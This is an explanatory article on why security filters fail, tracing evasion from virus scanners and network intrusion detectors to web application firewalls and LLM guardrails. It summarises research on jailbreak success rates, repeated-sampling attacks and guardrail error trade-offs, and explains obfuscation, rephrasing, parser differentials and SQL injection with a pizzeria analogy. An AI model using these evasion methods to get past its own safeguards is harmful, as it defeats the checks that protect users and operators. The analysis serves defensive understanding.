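# Why web application firewalls and LLM guardrails are easy to bypass: filter evasion from 1984 to 2026

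## What a filter does and how its errors are counted

A security filter inspects a message and decides whether to pass it on to another system. Virus scanners do this for files, and spam filters do it for email. Network intrusion detectors inspect network traffic, though many only raise an alarm and leave the blocking to a person. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects the requests that browsers and other programs send to a website. A guardrail inspects the text that goes into or comes out of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Filter evasion means getting a harmful message past the filter while keeping its effect. Attackers have repeatedly evaded all of these filters, for similar reasons.

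### Sender, filter and target

A sender writes a message, a filter inspects it, and a target (the system behind the filter) interprets the message and acts on it. The filter has to predict what the target would do with the message without acting on it, usually in a fraction of a second. Much of the difficulty of filtering comes from having to make this prediction about a program that is often larger and more complicated than the filter.

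For a WAF, the target is a web application such as a shop or a forum. *Web Application Firewall*, a page in the old wiki of the software security foundation OWASP, describes a WAF as a set of rules for a conversation over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. It adds that a WAF can be thought of as a reverse proxy, a machine that stands in front of a server and receives its traffic first. According to *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025), a typical rule names a field of the request, an operator, a value and an action. For example, a rule might block a request if its "comment" field contains a certain database command. A request that matches no rule goes through to the application.

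A guardrail has the same position in front of a language model, and there is often a second one behind it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the user's prompt. The inner filter checks the prompt and the outer filter checks the answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a language model system to do what its safeguards should prevent. It therefore has to get past the input check, make the model comply, and get the answer past the output check.

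The middle step is easy to confuse with the other two. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals come from the same network that would otherwise write the answer. A guardrail is separate software, which an operator can swap or retune without changing the model. Studies often confuse the two, or measure one and draw conclusions about both. Xin and colleagues complain that earlier jailbreak research studied only models and ignored the filters around them. In their own tests without a guardrail, a published attack called Adaptive got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for 97% of 417 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to serve as a guardrail, flagged practically all of the same attack's prompts. Another attack, CodeChameleon, disguises the request as a coding task, and about a fifth of its attempts got past Llama Guard's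 checks on both prompt and answer.

That is good news for filters, but most of these attacks came from people trying to beat a model's refusals, and nobody had designed them to beat Llama Guard as well. An adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the filter and changes the attack in response, is a harder test.

### Signatures, classifiers and lists

Filters use signatures, classifiers, or both. A signature is a fixed pattern or rule that matches known attacks. In a WAF it is often a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. Signatures are fast, and an engineer can look up exactly why one matched, but they do poorly on attacks that differ from the ones their writers had in mind. A classifier is a model trained on examples that scores a message as harmful or harmless. It can catch attacks for which nobody wrote a rule, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a signature's.

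Filters also differ in whether they use a blocklist, which lists what to refuse, or an allowlist, which lists what to accept and refuses the rest. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, includes incomplete blocklists in its catalogue of common software weaknesses because they often cover only the best-known bad inputs, and attackers look for others. GitHub (2022), the code-hosting company, also ranks blocklists below allowlists in its advice to developers, but adds that a blocklist still stops many attacks. For example, it sees no reason to allow angle brackets in a user name.

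Allowlists work when the range of valid input is narrow. A telephone number, for example, consists of digits and perhaps a plus sign. Email addresses are harder, because the official standards permit some very strange ones, and GitHub points out that a valid address can still carry an attack. For a general chatbot, valid input is more or less any sentence in any language. Nobody can write that list, so the chatbot's guardrails have to describe what is bad, either by rule or by example.

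### Three ways past a pineapple filter

Suppose a pizzeria takes orders through a web form, and a language model turns each order into instructions for the kitchen. The owner objects to pineapple on pizza, so a filter in front of the model blocks any order containing the word "pineapple".

A customer can write "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e", or spell the word backwards and ask the kitchen to reverse it, so that the banned string never appears in the order. In this technique, called obfuscation, the customer changes how the message is written or encoded, but the target still recovers the same content.

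Or the customer can ask for "the fruit that makes a pizza Hawaiian". This is rephrasing, asking for the same result in different words. Every word is spelled normally, so there is nothing to decode.

The last way needs no disguise at all. The customer submits a form that contains the field "topping" twice, first with "ham" and then with "pineapple". If the filter checks only the first field and the kitchen software uses only the last, the banned word goes through in full view. This is a parser differential, a case where filter and target read the same bytes differently. Akhavani and colleagues built their attacks on WAFs in this way: they left the attack itself untouched and altered only the structure of the request around it, so that the firewall misread the request and the application did not. (In the network version, filter and target reassemble the same packets into different messages.)

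The three evasions need different repairs. The owner can counter obfuscation with normalisation, which means rewriting a message into one standard form before inspecting it. If the filter first removes all punctuation and spaces and converts the text to lower case, the hyphens no longer hide the word, although the backwards spelling still does. To stop the doubled field, the owner has to make the filter and the kitchen parse forms identically, or reject every form with two toppings, because no improvement to the word list would help. Rephrasing is the hardest to stop, because a filter that recognises every description of a pineapple needs something like the target's own grasp of language.

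Repairs can also make a filter block harmless text. If a filter removes punctuation and spaces before it looks for the word "pineapple", it will find that word in the order "Leave it by the big pine. Apple juice too, please." and block the order, even though the customer only wanted apple juice.

### Moving the threshold

The apple juice order is a false positive, a harmless message that the filter blocks. A false negative is a harmful message that it lets through. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, says that no such system can eliminate both, and that reducing one usually increases the other. Operators usually control this trade-off by setting a threshold. The filter gives each message a score and blocks it if the score reaches the threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

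The Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of signatures that many WAFs use or build on. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each matching rule in version 3 adds points to a running total instead of blocking anything by itself. A rule of the most serious grade adds 5 points, and rules of the lesser grades add 4, 3 or 2. By default the firewall blocks a request whose total reaches 5, so one match of the most serious grade is enough. The firewall scores the application's response separately, with a threshold of 4.

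A threshold of 10 would miss every rare attack that only one rule covers, which is worse than missing somewhat more attacks of every kind. Such an attack can never collect more than 5 points. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field), so a real attack of that kind can easily collect 15 or 20 points and would still trip the higher threshold.

This has led to open disagreement over where to set the threshold. Cloudflare, which runs the same rule set for its customers, offers thresholds of 60, 40 and 25, with 40 as the default, and cautions that at 25 an ordinary file upload may trigger a block. OWASP CRS names Cloudflare in its documentation as a vendor whose default is far too high and says this "will result in bypasses". Presumably a company with many customers who never tune their rules would rather miss some attacks than break those customers'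 uploads. The rule writers have a point too, because an attack that matches only one rule may score too low to be blocked.

CRS has another setting, which controls how many rules are switched on. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, from one that hardly ever produces a false alarm to one that detects almost every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. In netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, 10,000 test requests to a website running the publishing software Drupal set off more than 28,000 false alarms at the strictest level, before any tuning. There were more alarms than requests because several rules can fire on one request. OWASP CRS warns that an owner facing many false alarms may turn the filter off entirely.

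The same choice applies to guardrails. Xin and colleagues tested six guardrails on 417 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and 417 harmless requests on matching topics.

| Filter, as tested by Xin and colleagues | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a detector | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
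| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |

PromptGuard flagged every request, harmful or harmless, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell them apart. Its detection rates in the same study's jailbreak tests were among the best, but they mean very little given the false positive rate in the right-hand column. The table also shows that the trade-off between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones holds when an owner moves a single filter's threshold, but much less between filters: Llama Guard flagged twice as many harmful requests as InjecGuard at the same false positive rate. The false positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the harmless requests were deliberately difficult (one asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved). Some operators deliberately choose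 a strict threshold and accept a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though it rates them as probably harmless.

### Why most alarms can be false

A false positive rate of 1% can be too high when attacks are rare, and people are bad at taking this rarity into account. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

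The same rates work out as follows for a filter that inspects a million requests, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of its 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or just under 1%. In the notation of Bayes' theorem,

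P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098.

Catching more attacks barely helps. Even if the filter caught all 100, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%. This is why Axelsson called the false alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection, and warned that making a signature more general to catch more variations of an attack also causes more false alarms. The apple juice order is a small example of this.

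Axelsson's example was a modest computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the system flagged all of these, a false alarm on one in every 100,000 harmless records would mean that only about two thirds of its alarms were real. With a false alarm on one in every 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to check the alarms.

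Axelsson acknowledged that these frequencies were assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If 1% of requests were attacks, which does not seem absurd for a public website that automated tools scan all day, half of the alarms would be real at the same error rates. The false alarms use up an analyst's time in a system that only alerts, but in one that blocks requests, they stop 9,999 people who did nothing wrong.

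### Why an average block rate misleads

The other column of the table looks very good, with only one attack among the 989,902 messages that passed. That may accurately describe a day's traffic, but an attacker will try more than once.

If each new variant of an attack has a probability p of passing the filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K variants passes is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a filter that blocks 99% of variants, p is 1%, and the chance passes one half at 69 variants. It is about 60% at 90 attempts, a figure given in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), and about 95% at 300. With a filter ten times better, which passes one variant in a thousand, the chance after 300 variants is only about 26%, but it reaches 95% after about 3,000, and an attacker with a script may need only an afternoon to try the extra variants.

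The calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. Repeating a message doesn't help the attacker if the filter always gives it the same verdict, and similar variants tend to fail together. If the filter strips hyphens, three hundred ways of putting hyphens into "pineapple" amount to one attempt, and 95% is far too high. The figure can be too low for an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and makes the next variant more likely to pass than the last.

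Requests also differ in difficulty, which an average doesn't show. If 1 request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average pass rate is 1%, and 300 attempts at each request still get only 1% of them through. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the in-between cases by letting the probability of success vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that fail on all N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, which can be far slower than the simple formula predicts. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, for example, the average is still 1%, but 300 attempts succeed on only about 29% of requests instead of 95%.

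Feng and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks of language models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that only scrambles the surface of the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on a single attempt but better by the fifteenth.

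Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023, with no jailbreak. The model refused all 50 on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times without changing the wording, at a common setting for the randomness of the model's replies, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The test covered trained refusals with no guardrail present, on a model that is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Still, the result shows that a refusal rate from single tries can be nearly useless for predicting what a persistent user will get.

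Published success rates are hard to compare for the same reason. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing measurements that aren't comparable. For example, in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests to the open model Vicuna, and a science-fiction role-play called DeepInception succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses, while DeepInception had one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%.

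## Virus scanners and network intrusion detection, 1984 to 2001

### Why no virus scanner can always be right

The theory of virus detection begins with Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987), whose main argument had already appeared in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Cohen defines a virus as any program that can infect other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into them. A virus need not do any damage, and one of Cohen's examples compresses files to save disk space after asking the user's permission. In 1983 Cohen wrote a virus in eight hours and, with permission, tested it five times on a shared Unix computer. It gained full control every time, on average in under half an hour, and infected even users who knew about the test.

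Cohen asked whether some program D could examine any program at all and always answer correctly whether it is a virus. To show that none can, suppose that D exists. A programmer could then write a program C that contains a copy of D and follows two steps:

1. Run D on C itself.
2. If D answers "virus", infect nothing. If D answers "not a virus", infect another program.

If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies C as not a virus, C infects another program, so D is wrong. Therefore, a D that is always correct can't exist. Alan Turing had used the same kind of self-reference in 1936 to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

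Cohen's proof shows that every scanner must fail on at least one peculiar program, but not that it must fail often or on any virus that somebody is likely to write. A scanner could handle C by flagging every program that contains a copy of the scanner, which would produce a few false positives. A scanner that flags everything misses no viruses, much as PromptGuard missed no harmful requests. The difference between ruling out a perfect scanner and proving a minimum error rate also matters for the limits that researchers have since proved for filters in front of language models.

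Cohen extended the argument to variants of a single virus. A virus can insert useless statements among its instructions each time it copies itself, so it can take a huge number of forms. No program can always decide whether two such forms do the same thing, because both forms could contain a copy of that program and act contrary to its result. If the program reports that they are equivalent, one form prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it reports that they differ, neither prints anything, so they behave identically.

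Detecting a virus by its behaviour runs into the same problem as detecting it by the appearance of its code. Viruses use the same system services as ordinary programs, and a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under Cohen's definition. The compiler does this only when given certain inputs, so a behavioural detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance.

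Cohen stated that a scanner can still catch any particular virus. The sample virus in the paper puts the line "1234567" at the start of each file it infects so that it can identify files it has already infected. A modified run command could block any file that begins with that line. An attacker who knew of this check would change the marker to "123456", and the defender would need a new rule.

Cohen also wrote that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected", which is reasonable for a virus with a fixed form but not true in general. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists Cohen's theorem and the existence of undetectable viruses among the field's most important impossibility results.

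Cohen suggested that a practical detector could accept some false alarms and some missed viruses while still catching a large number. For example, a system could count events that are rare in normal use and raise an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can design a virus to stay below it, but the threshold still helps because staying below it slows the virus's spread.

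### Polymorphic viruses and emulation

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) calls the first antivirus programs "glorified string-searching programs". For each virus, a researcher found a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy and nowhere else, and added it to the scanner's list of signatures. Searching whole files was slow on the computers of the time, so scanners searched only part of each file. Almost all viruses were under 4 kilobytes long, and most attached themselves to the beginning or end of a file, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program.

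Virus writers responded with encryption. A customer could do the same at the pizzeria, where the filter blocks the word "pineapple", by ordering "qjofbqqmf" with the instruction "move each letter back by one". The next order could be "rkpgcrrng", with the instruction "move each letter back by two". Neither order contains the banned word, and the two scrambled words have little in common. But both orders contain the phrase "move each letter back by", so the owner can use it as a signature.

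An encrypted virus has the same weakness. Its body looks different in each infected file because the key changes, but its short decryption routine must stay readable so that the computer can run it. Scanners began to look for these routines, most of which contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. Signatures this short sometimes matched harmless programs, so scanners checked matches by trying to undo a few simple kinds of encryption and looking for the virus underneath, a technique known as x-raying.

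A polymorphic virus varies the decryption routine as well. In the pizzeria, one order would contain the instruction "replace every letter with the one before it", and another would contain "where I write B, read A, and so on through the alphabet". A component of the virus called a mutation engine writes a new routine for every infection. Some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines, according to Nachenberg. Each routine recovers the same virus body, but no fixed string of bytes appears in every copy, so no single signature can match them all.

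The first widespread polymorphic infections came in 1991, from the viruses Tequila and Maltese Amoeba, according to Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996). A year later the virus writer known as Dark Avenger, who wrote Maltese Amoeba, gave other virus writers a ready-made mutation engine with instructions, so they no longer had to understand how to build one. By 1996 polymorphic viruses made up only about 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses. Symantec counted just 20 in circulation, but two of these were among the 20 most common viruses of any kind.

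Antivirus companies first wrote a separate detection program for each polymorphic virus. Writing one could take days or months, and the results were unreliable because a decryption routine can look much like part of a legitimate program. They then developed a better method, emulation, which they called generic decryption. The scanner loads a suspect file into a simulated computer and runs it there, where it can do no damage. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the decryption routine runs first and unscrambles the virus body. The scanner periodically searches the simulated memory for ordinary signatures and finds the body, which is the same in every copy of the virus.

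Emulation normalises a virus by running it. The virus has to remove its disguise to work, so the scanner doesn't need to decode it. Nachenberg reported that with emulation, a researcher could add detection for a new polymorphic virus within minutes or hours.

A scanner that emulates files has to decide when to stop. Five minutes of emulation per file would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but nobody would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would miss viruses that begin with a stretch of code that does nothing. Because of Turing's halting problem, a scanner can't in general work out in advance how long a program must run before a virus in it becomes detectable.

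Scanners dealt with this by using rules about behaviour. In Symantec's example, the scanner starts with a 10% probability of infection and keeps emulating the program while that figure is above zero. If the program calculates a value and overwrites it without using it, the probability rises by 1.2 percentage points, because polymorphic viruses often do pointless arithmetic as camouflage. The probability falls by 5 points if the program runs 100 instructions without writing to memory, and by 15 if it calls the operating system, so one such call at the start ends the emulation. A virus writer who knew the rules could presumably exploit them, a weakness Cohen had pointed out in any known threshold.

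Such rules also interfered with one another. Symantec warned that if a researcher adjusted rules tuned for 500 viruses to catch 5 new ones, the rules might miss 10 of the original 500. Symantec had a reason to emphasize this problem because it was promoting a replacement called Striker. Striker kept a profile of each known polymorphic virus and mutation engine, and stopped emulating a file once the file's behaviour matched none of them. This saved time on clean files but helped little against an engine Symantec had never studied.

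Symantec also admitted that a few viruses already resisted emulation, and described how others might. A virus could decrypt itself only half the time, or wait for the user to press a key, which never happens in the simulated computer. Speed also remained a problem. According to Stepan's *Defeating polymorphism*, a very complex virus can take unreasonably long to decrypt because emulated code runs much more slowly than code on a real processor. Most of the praise for emulation here comes from Carey Nachenberg, who developed Striker and wrote both Symantec's paper and the 1997 article, so it should be treated with some caution. Still, emulation made signatures useful again against viruses designed to defeat them.

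### Monitors and hosts that read different words

An emulator has the whole file and a fairly good copy of the machine that will run it, but a network intrusion detector has neither. It reads copies of the packets (small blocks of data) that pass along a network, and it must predict how the receiving computers, or hosts, will interpret them. Packets can arrive in the wrong order, so those sent under TCP, the protocol that carries most connections, have sequence numbers that the host uses to reassemble them. Network equipment may also split a packet into fragments, each marked with its position in the original.

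Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that packets alone don't contain enough information for a monitor to determine reliably how the receiving host will interpret them. They described two ways to exploit this, both parser differentials.

In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the host does not. Suppose a sender puts each letter of "pineapple" in its own packet and adds a packet containing "x" in the middle. Every packet carries a limit on how many machines may forward it. If the sender sets this limit so that the "x" packet passes the monitor but expires before reaching the host, the monitor reads "pinexapple" and the host reads "pineapple".

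In an evasion attack, the host accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. If the monitor discards the packet with the "n" because of an oddity that the host tolerates, it reads "pieapple" and again finds nothing to report. Making the monitor less strict reduces evasion but makes insertion easier, and making it stricter does the reverse, so the monitor has to be exactly as strict as the host to prevent both.

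Overlapping fragments show why this can be impossible. Suppose the pizzeria has also banned the word "grape". The sender splits a five-letter word into two fragments that both contain a fourth letter, and sends the later part first. (Real fragments have to begin at multiples of eight bytes, but single letters are easier to follow.)

| Letter position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
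| Fragment that arrives first | | | | p | e |
| Fragment that arrives second | g | r | a | t | |
| Word on a host that keeps the old letter | g | r | a | p | e |
| Word on a monitor that takes the new letter | g | r | a | t | e |

The host receives the banned word, while the monitor reads a harmless one. Neither has a bug in the usual sense, because operating systems handled overlapping data differently. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 always kept the old data, while Linux took the new data in an overlap of this kind. Solaris 2.6 kept the old data when it reassembled fragments but took the new data in the equivalent TCP case. No single rule is correct for a monitor that protects a mixture of these systems, so it would have to know which system each host runs.

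### Four products and one test string

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products: RealSecure from Internet Security Systems, NetRanger from WheelGroup, SessionWall-3 from AbirNet, and NFR from Network Flight Recorder. They chose a request string from a well-known attack on web servers, which all four products recognised when it arrived normally. They then sent the string in various distorted forms to a computer running FreeBSD 2.2, a Unix system. In almost every test, a program on that computer printed whatever it received, so they knew whether the product should have raised an alarm.

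They defined 27 tests, though they could not run all of them on every product. Some of the results were as follows.

| How the test string arrived | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| In fragments, complete and in order | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| In the packet that opens the connection | Detected | Missed | Missed | Detected |
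| With fake connection-opening packets mixed in | Detected | Not tested | Missed | Missed |
| In packets with a wrong TCP checksum, which the host discards | False alarm | False alarm | Correctly ignored | False alarm |

Attackers didn't need to overlap fragments, because none of the products detected the string even when the fragments arrived in order. NFR could reassemble fragments, but it failed to search for the string in TCP connections that arrived in fragments. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade every product they tested, and suspected that the vendors had hardly tested them against such traffic.

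Ptacek and Newsham stressed that these results don't rank the products, since one bug could cause a whole group of failures. They had only limited access to NetRanger, on another organisation's network, and the NFR they tested was a beta version of a general monitoring tool that a customer could reprogram. But the basic finding doesn't depend on comparing the products closely. Vern Paxson of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory independently described several of the same attacks at about the same time.

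Vendors could fix many of the faults. For example, a monitor can verify checksums and discard packets that fail, as nearly all hosts do. But it can't resolve the ambiguity in overlapping fragments or forwarding limits without outside information about the hosts and the network. Ptacek and Newsham suggested that it could at least raise an alarm about such traffic, although an alarm that doesn't identify the attack is much less useful. Strange packets also occur when there is no attack, and because real attacks are rare, many of these alarms would be false.

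An attacker could also overload the monitor, which has to track connections for every host on the network, while each host tracks only its own. A flood of fragments that never form complete packets can fill the monitor's memory. The monitor reads copies of the traffic and doesn't control the network, so if it crashes, packets keep arriving without being inspected, which engineers call failing open.

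Attackers could also exploit false alarms. Some products blocked the sender's address when they detected an apparent attack, but a sender can forge the address on a packet. An attacker could therefore send fake attacks that appeared to come from an essential service, such as the servers that look up internet addresses, and the product would block that service. Ptacek and Newsham advised operators not to let their monitors react automatically to attacks that are easy to forge.

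### Normalising the traffic

The main reply came three years later, when Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed placing a machine called a traffic normaliser in front of both the monitor and the hosts. It would rewrite all incoming packets so that only one interpretation was possible. Other researchers had independently arrived at the same basic idea, which they called protocol scrubbing.

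The normaliser would reassemble the two fragments above into one word and forward the result. If it kept the old letter, the monitor would read "grape" and raise an alarm. If it took the new letter, the host would receive "grate", and the attack would fail. How the host would have treated the original fragments doesn't matter, because it never receives them. The normaliser also prevents the forwarding-limit trick by raising any limit that is too low, so that the extra "x" reaches the host as well as the monitor.

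Handley and colleagues preferred this to several alternatives. A detector on every host would know exactly what that host received, but the operator would lose the advantage of watching a whole site cheaply from a few points. A database of every host's software and network position would resolve many ambiguities, but would be difficult to build and use for a large site.

A monitor could also follow every possible reading in parallel. This works if the whole connection has only two readings, but the number can double with each ambiguous packet. In an example from Handley and colleagues, each of four letters had two possible values, so the sender's text might be "root", "nice" or any of 14 other strings. With 30 such letters, the number of possible strings would exceed a billion.

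Mark Handley, Vern Paxson and Christian Kreibich looked for ambiguities by going through the headers of the main internet protocols. For each field, they asked what values it could hold, how an attacker might misuse them, and what a repair would break. They listed 73 repairs, which they called normalisations, and their program, norm, performed 54 of them at the time. They favoured repairing everything they could, even where they knew of no attack, because they expected to have missed some attacks.

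### What normalisation costs

The normaliser can drop a packet whose stated length is impossible without harming legitimate traffic, but other repairs interfere with features that networks use. The diagnostic program traceroute maps a path by sending packets with low forwarding limits, so it stops working properly when the normaliser raises them. These limits also remove packets caught in a loop, and if the loop passes through a normaliser that raises the limits, the packets may circulate forever. Clearing the flag that forbids fragmentation prevents senders from discovering the largest packet size that a path can carry. Handley and colleagues thought that engineers tended to undervalue such features, and they left most repairs for each site to switch on or off.

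The normaliser must also keep a record of each connection. It has to store data until the host acknowledges it, so that the sender can't later send a different version of the same text. Deciding when to delete a record is difficult. Either side can end a TCP connection with a reset packet, but the packet may get lost or the host may reject it. If the record is deleted too early, an attacker can continue on a connection the normaliser no longer tracks. If the normaliser keeps every record, its memory fills up even when the traffic is harmless.

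Handley and colleagues solved this by sending a small probe after each reset to check whether the host has closed the connection. If it has, the host replies with its own reset, and the normaliser deletes the record only after receiving that reply.

A restart erases all the normaliser's records. Operators restart such machines from time to time, so an attacker can keep a connection open and wait. After a restart, the normaliser can use a similar probe to identify which connections are real, but it can't recover everything. For example, two computers may agree on a scaling factor for the amount of data in transit, which they exchange only when the connection opens. Unless the normaliser has permanent storage for this number, it can avoid the ambiguity only by removing the scaling option from every new connection, which slows fast long-distance transfers.

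An attacker can exhaust this memory by flooding the normaliser with incomplete fragments or fake connections, much as they can with a monitor. Unlike a monitor, the normaliser controls the traffic, so it can fail closed, refusing packets that it can't process safely. When memory runs short, it can discard connections that seem to be making no progress. But some of those may belong to legitimate users, so the attacker may cut people off from the site instead of getting an attack past the monitor.

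Handley and colleagues measured how fast norm could process traffic on a PC that cost less than $1,000. With recorded traffic from Lawrence Berkeley, it processed about 101,000 packets, or 397 megabits, a second. Sending every TCP packet twice reduced this to about 60,000 packets a second. Tiny fragments slowed it much more. When the researchers cut up the traffic and shuffled the fragments over intervals of 2,000 packets, norm could accept only 41 megabits a second. They judged the design fast enough for a site with a 100-megabit connection in each direction, although it would have to drop some traffic under a severe fragment attack. The tests ran entirely in memory, without moving packets through network cards, so they were somewhat favourable to norm.

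Even unlimited speed would not remove every ambiguity. TCP lets a sender mark a position in the data as urgent. If a sender transmits "robot" and marks the "b", the receiving application gets either "robot" or "root", depending on how its programmer configured the connection. A monitor can't determine which from the packets. Handley and colleagues didn't expect this to matter much, because every protocol they knew of fixed the setting for the whole connection, so a monitor would have only two readings to follow.

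The same lack of information about applications is a larger problem elsewhere. Handley and colleagues confined their normaliser to the protocols that deliver data, since it had no access to the state of every program that would use the data. The pizzeria's order form with two "topping" fields would pass through such a normaliser unchanged, because its packets are valid and the differences in interpretation arise only when software reads the form.

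## Web application firewalls and browser script filters, 2002 to 2019

Sellers of web application firewalls (WAFs) promised to close this gap with a filter that reads the form itself. Ivan Ristic started ModSecurity, a popular open-source WAF, in 2002 and worked on it until 2009. In *Protocol-Level Evasion of Web Application Firewalls* (2012), he described full parsing of HTTP and the many data formats sent over it as a WAF's main selling point. Network intrusion detectors generally did much less of this parsing.

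### How a payment-card rule made WAFs common

WAFs caught on slowly until the payment-card industry encouraged their use. Businesses that handle card data must follow a security standard called PCI DSS. SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* recounts that the standard gained requirement 6.6 in 2006. Businesses could meet it either by having specialists review the code of their web applications or by installing a firewall in front of them. The requirement was a recommendation until 30 June 2008, when it became compulsory.

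Ristic (2008), in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, expected most organisations to buy a firewall instead of doing a code review, which was long and very expensive. Ristic made a living from WAFs but worried that companies would choose them as "the less ugly choice" and might install them without ever actively using them.

The PCI Security Standards Council, the industry body behind the standard, tried to correct the impression that buying a WAF was enough. Its *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) said that a WAF did not remove the need for secure development, and that companies should ideally both review their applications and use a WAF. It expected a WAF to inspect an application's input and output, block or report attacks, and log its own actions. It also warned that an untuned WAF might block large uploads or text in foreign languages. But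 some in the industry boasted that a WAF was the best way to comply, according to SC Magazine's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches*.

### Why a text pattern is a poor substitute for a parser

The Council singled out SQL injection as a common way to break into systems that held card data. In *SQL injection*, Zdrnja (2011) traced the attack to a 1998 article in a hacker magazine and complained that it had just worked against two security companies, HBGary Federal and Barracuda Networks.

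Suppose the pizzeria's website puts each customer's name into a sentence for the kitchen:

`Make one pizza for "Ana".`

A customer then enters the name `Ana". Make ten pizzas for "Bob`, and the kitchen receives this:

`Make one pizza for "Ana". Make ten pizzas for "Bob".`

The programmer meant everything the customer typed to be a name, but the customer's quotation mark ended the name early, so the kitchen read the rest as a second command. In SQL injection, an attacker does the same to a database that takes commands in a language called SQL, and may be able to read or change its data.

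A filter could ban the quotation mark, but SQL usually uses an apostrophe to mark where a piece of text begins and ends, so the filter would also reject anyone called O'Brien. It could instead look for a quotation mark followed by a command word, but SQL allows comments and unusual kinds of blank space between words, and there are many ways to write the same command. To find where the name ends according to the database, the filter has to parse the command as the database would.

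In *Guns and Butter*, Hansen and Patterson (2005) gave a formal argument that a program that checks whether text belongs to a language must be at least as powerful as the simplest kind of machine that can generate it. Most advice to programmers at the time, if it covered such checks at all, recommended regular expressions, which are not powerful enough to check SQL.

Matching brackets illustrates the weakness. A regular expression, in the strict sense, corresponds to a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose a machine has five states and should accept only strings in which some opening brackets are followed by the same number of closing ones. There are six possible counts from zero to five opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If those counts are two and four, a machine that accepts two opening brackets followed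 by two closing ones also accepts four followed by two. Adding states only moves the error to longer strings.

SQL commands can contain brackets within brackets. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) found four places in the grammar of the PostgreSQL database where this nesting mattered in practice, although the designers of one SQL injection detector had thought it didn't.

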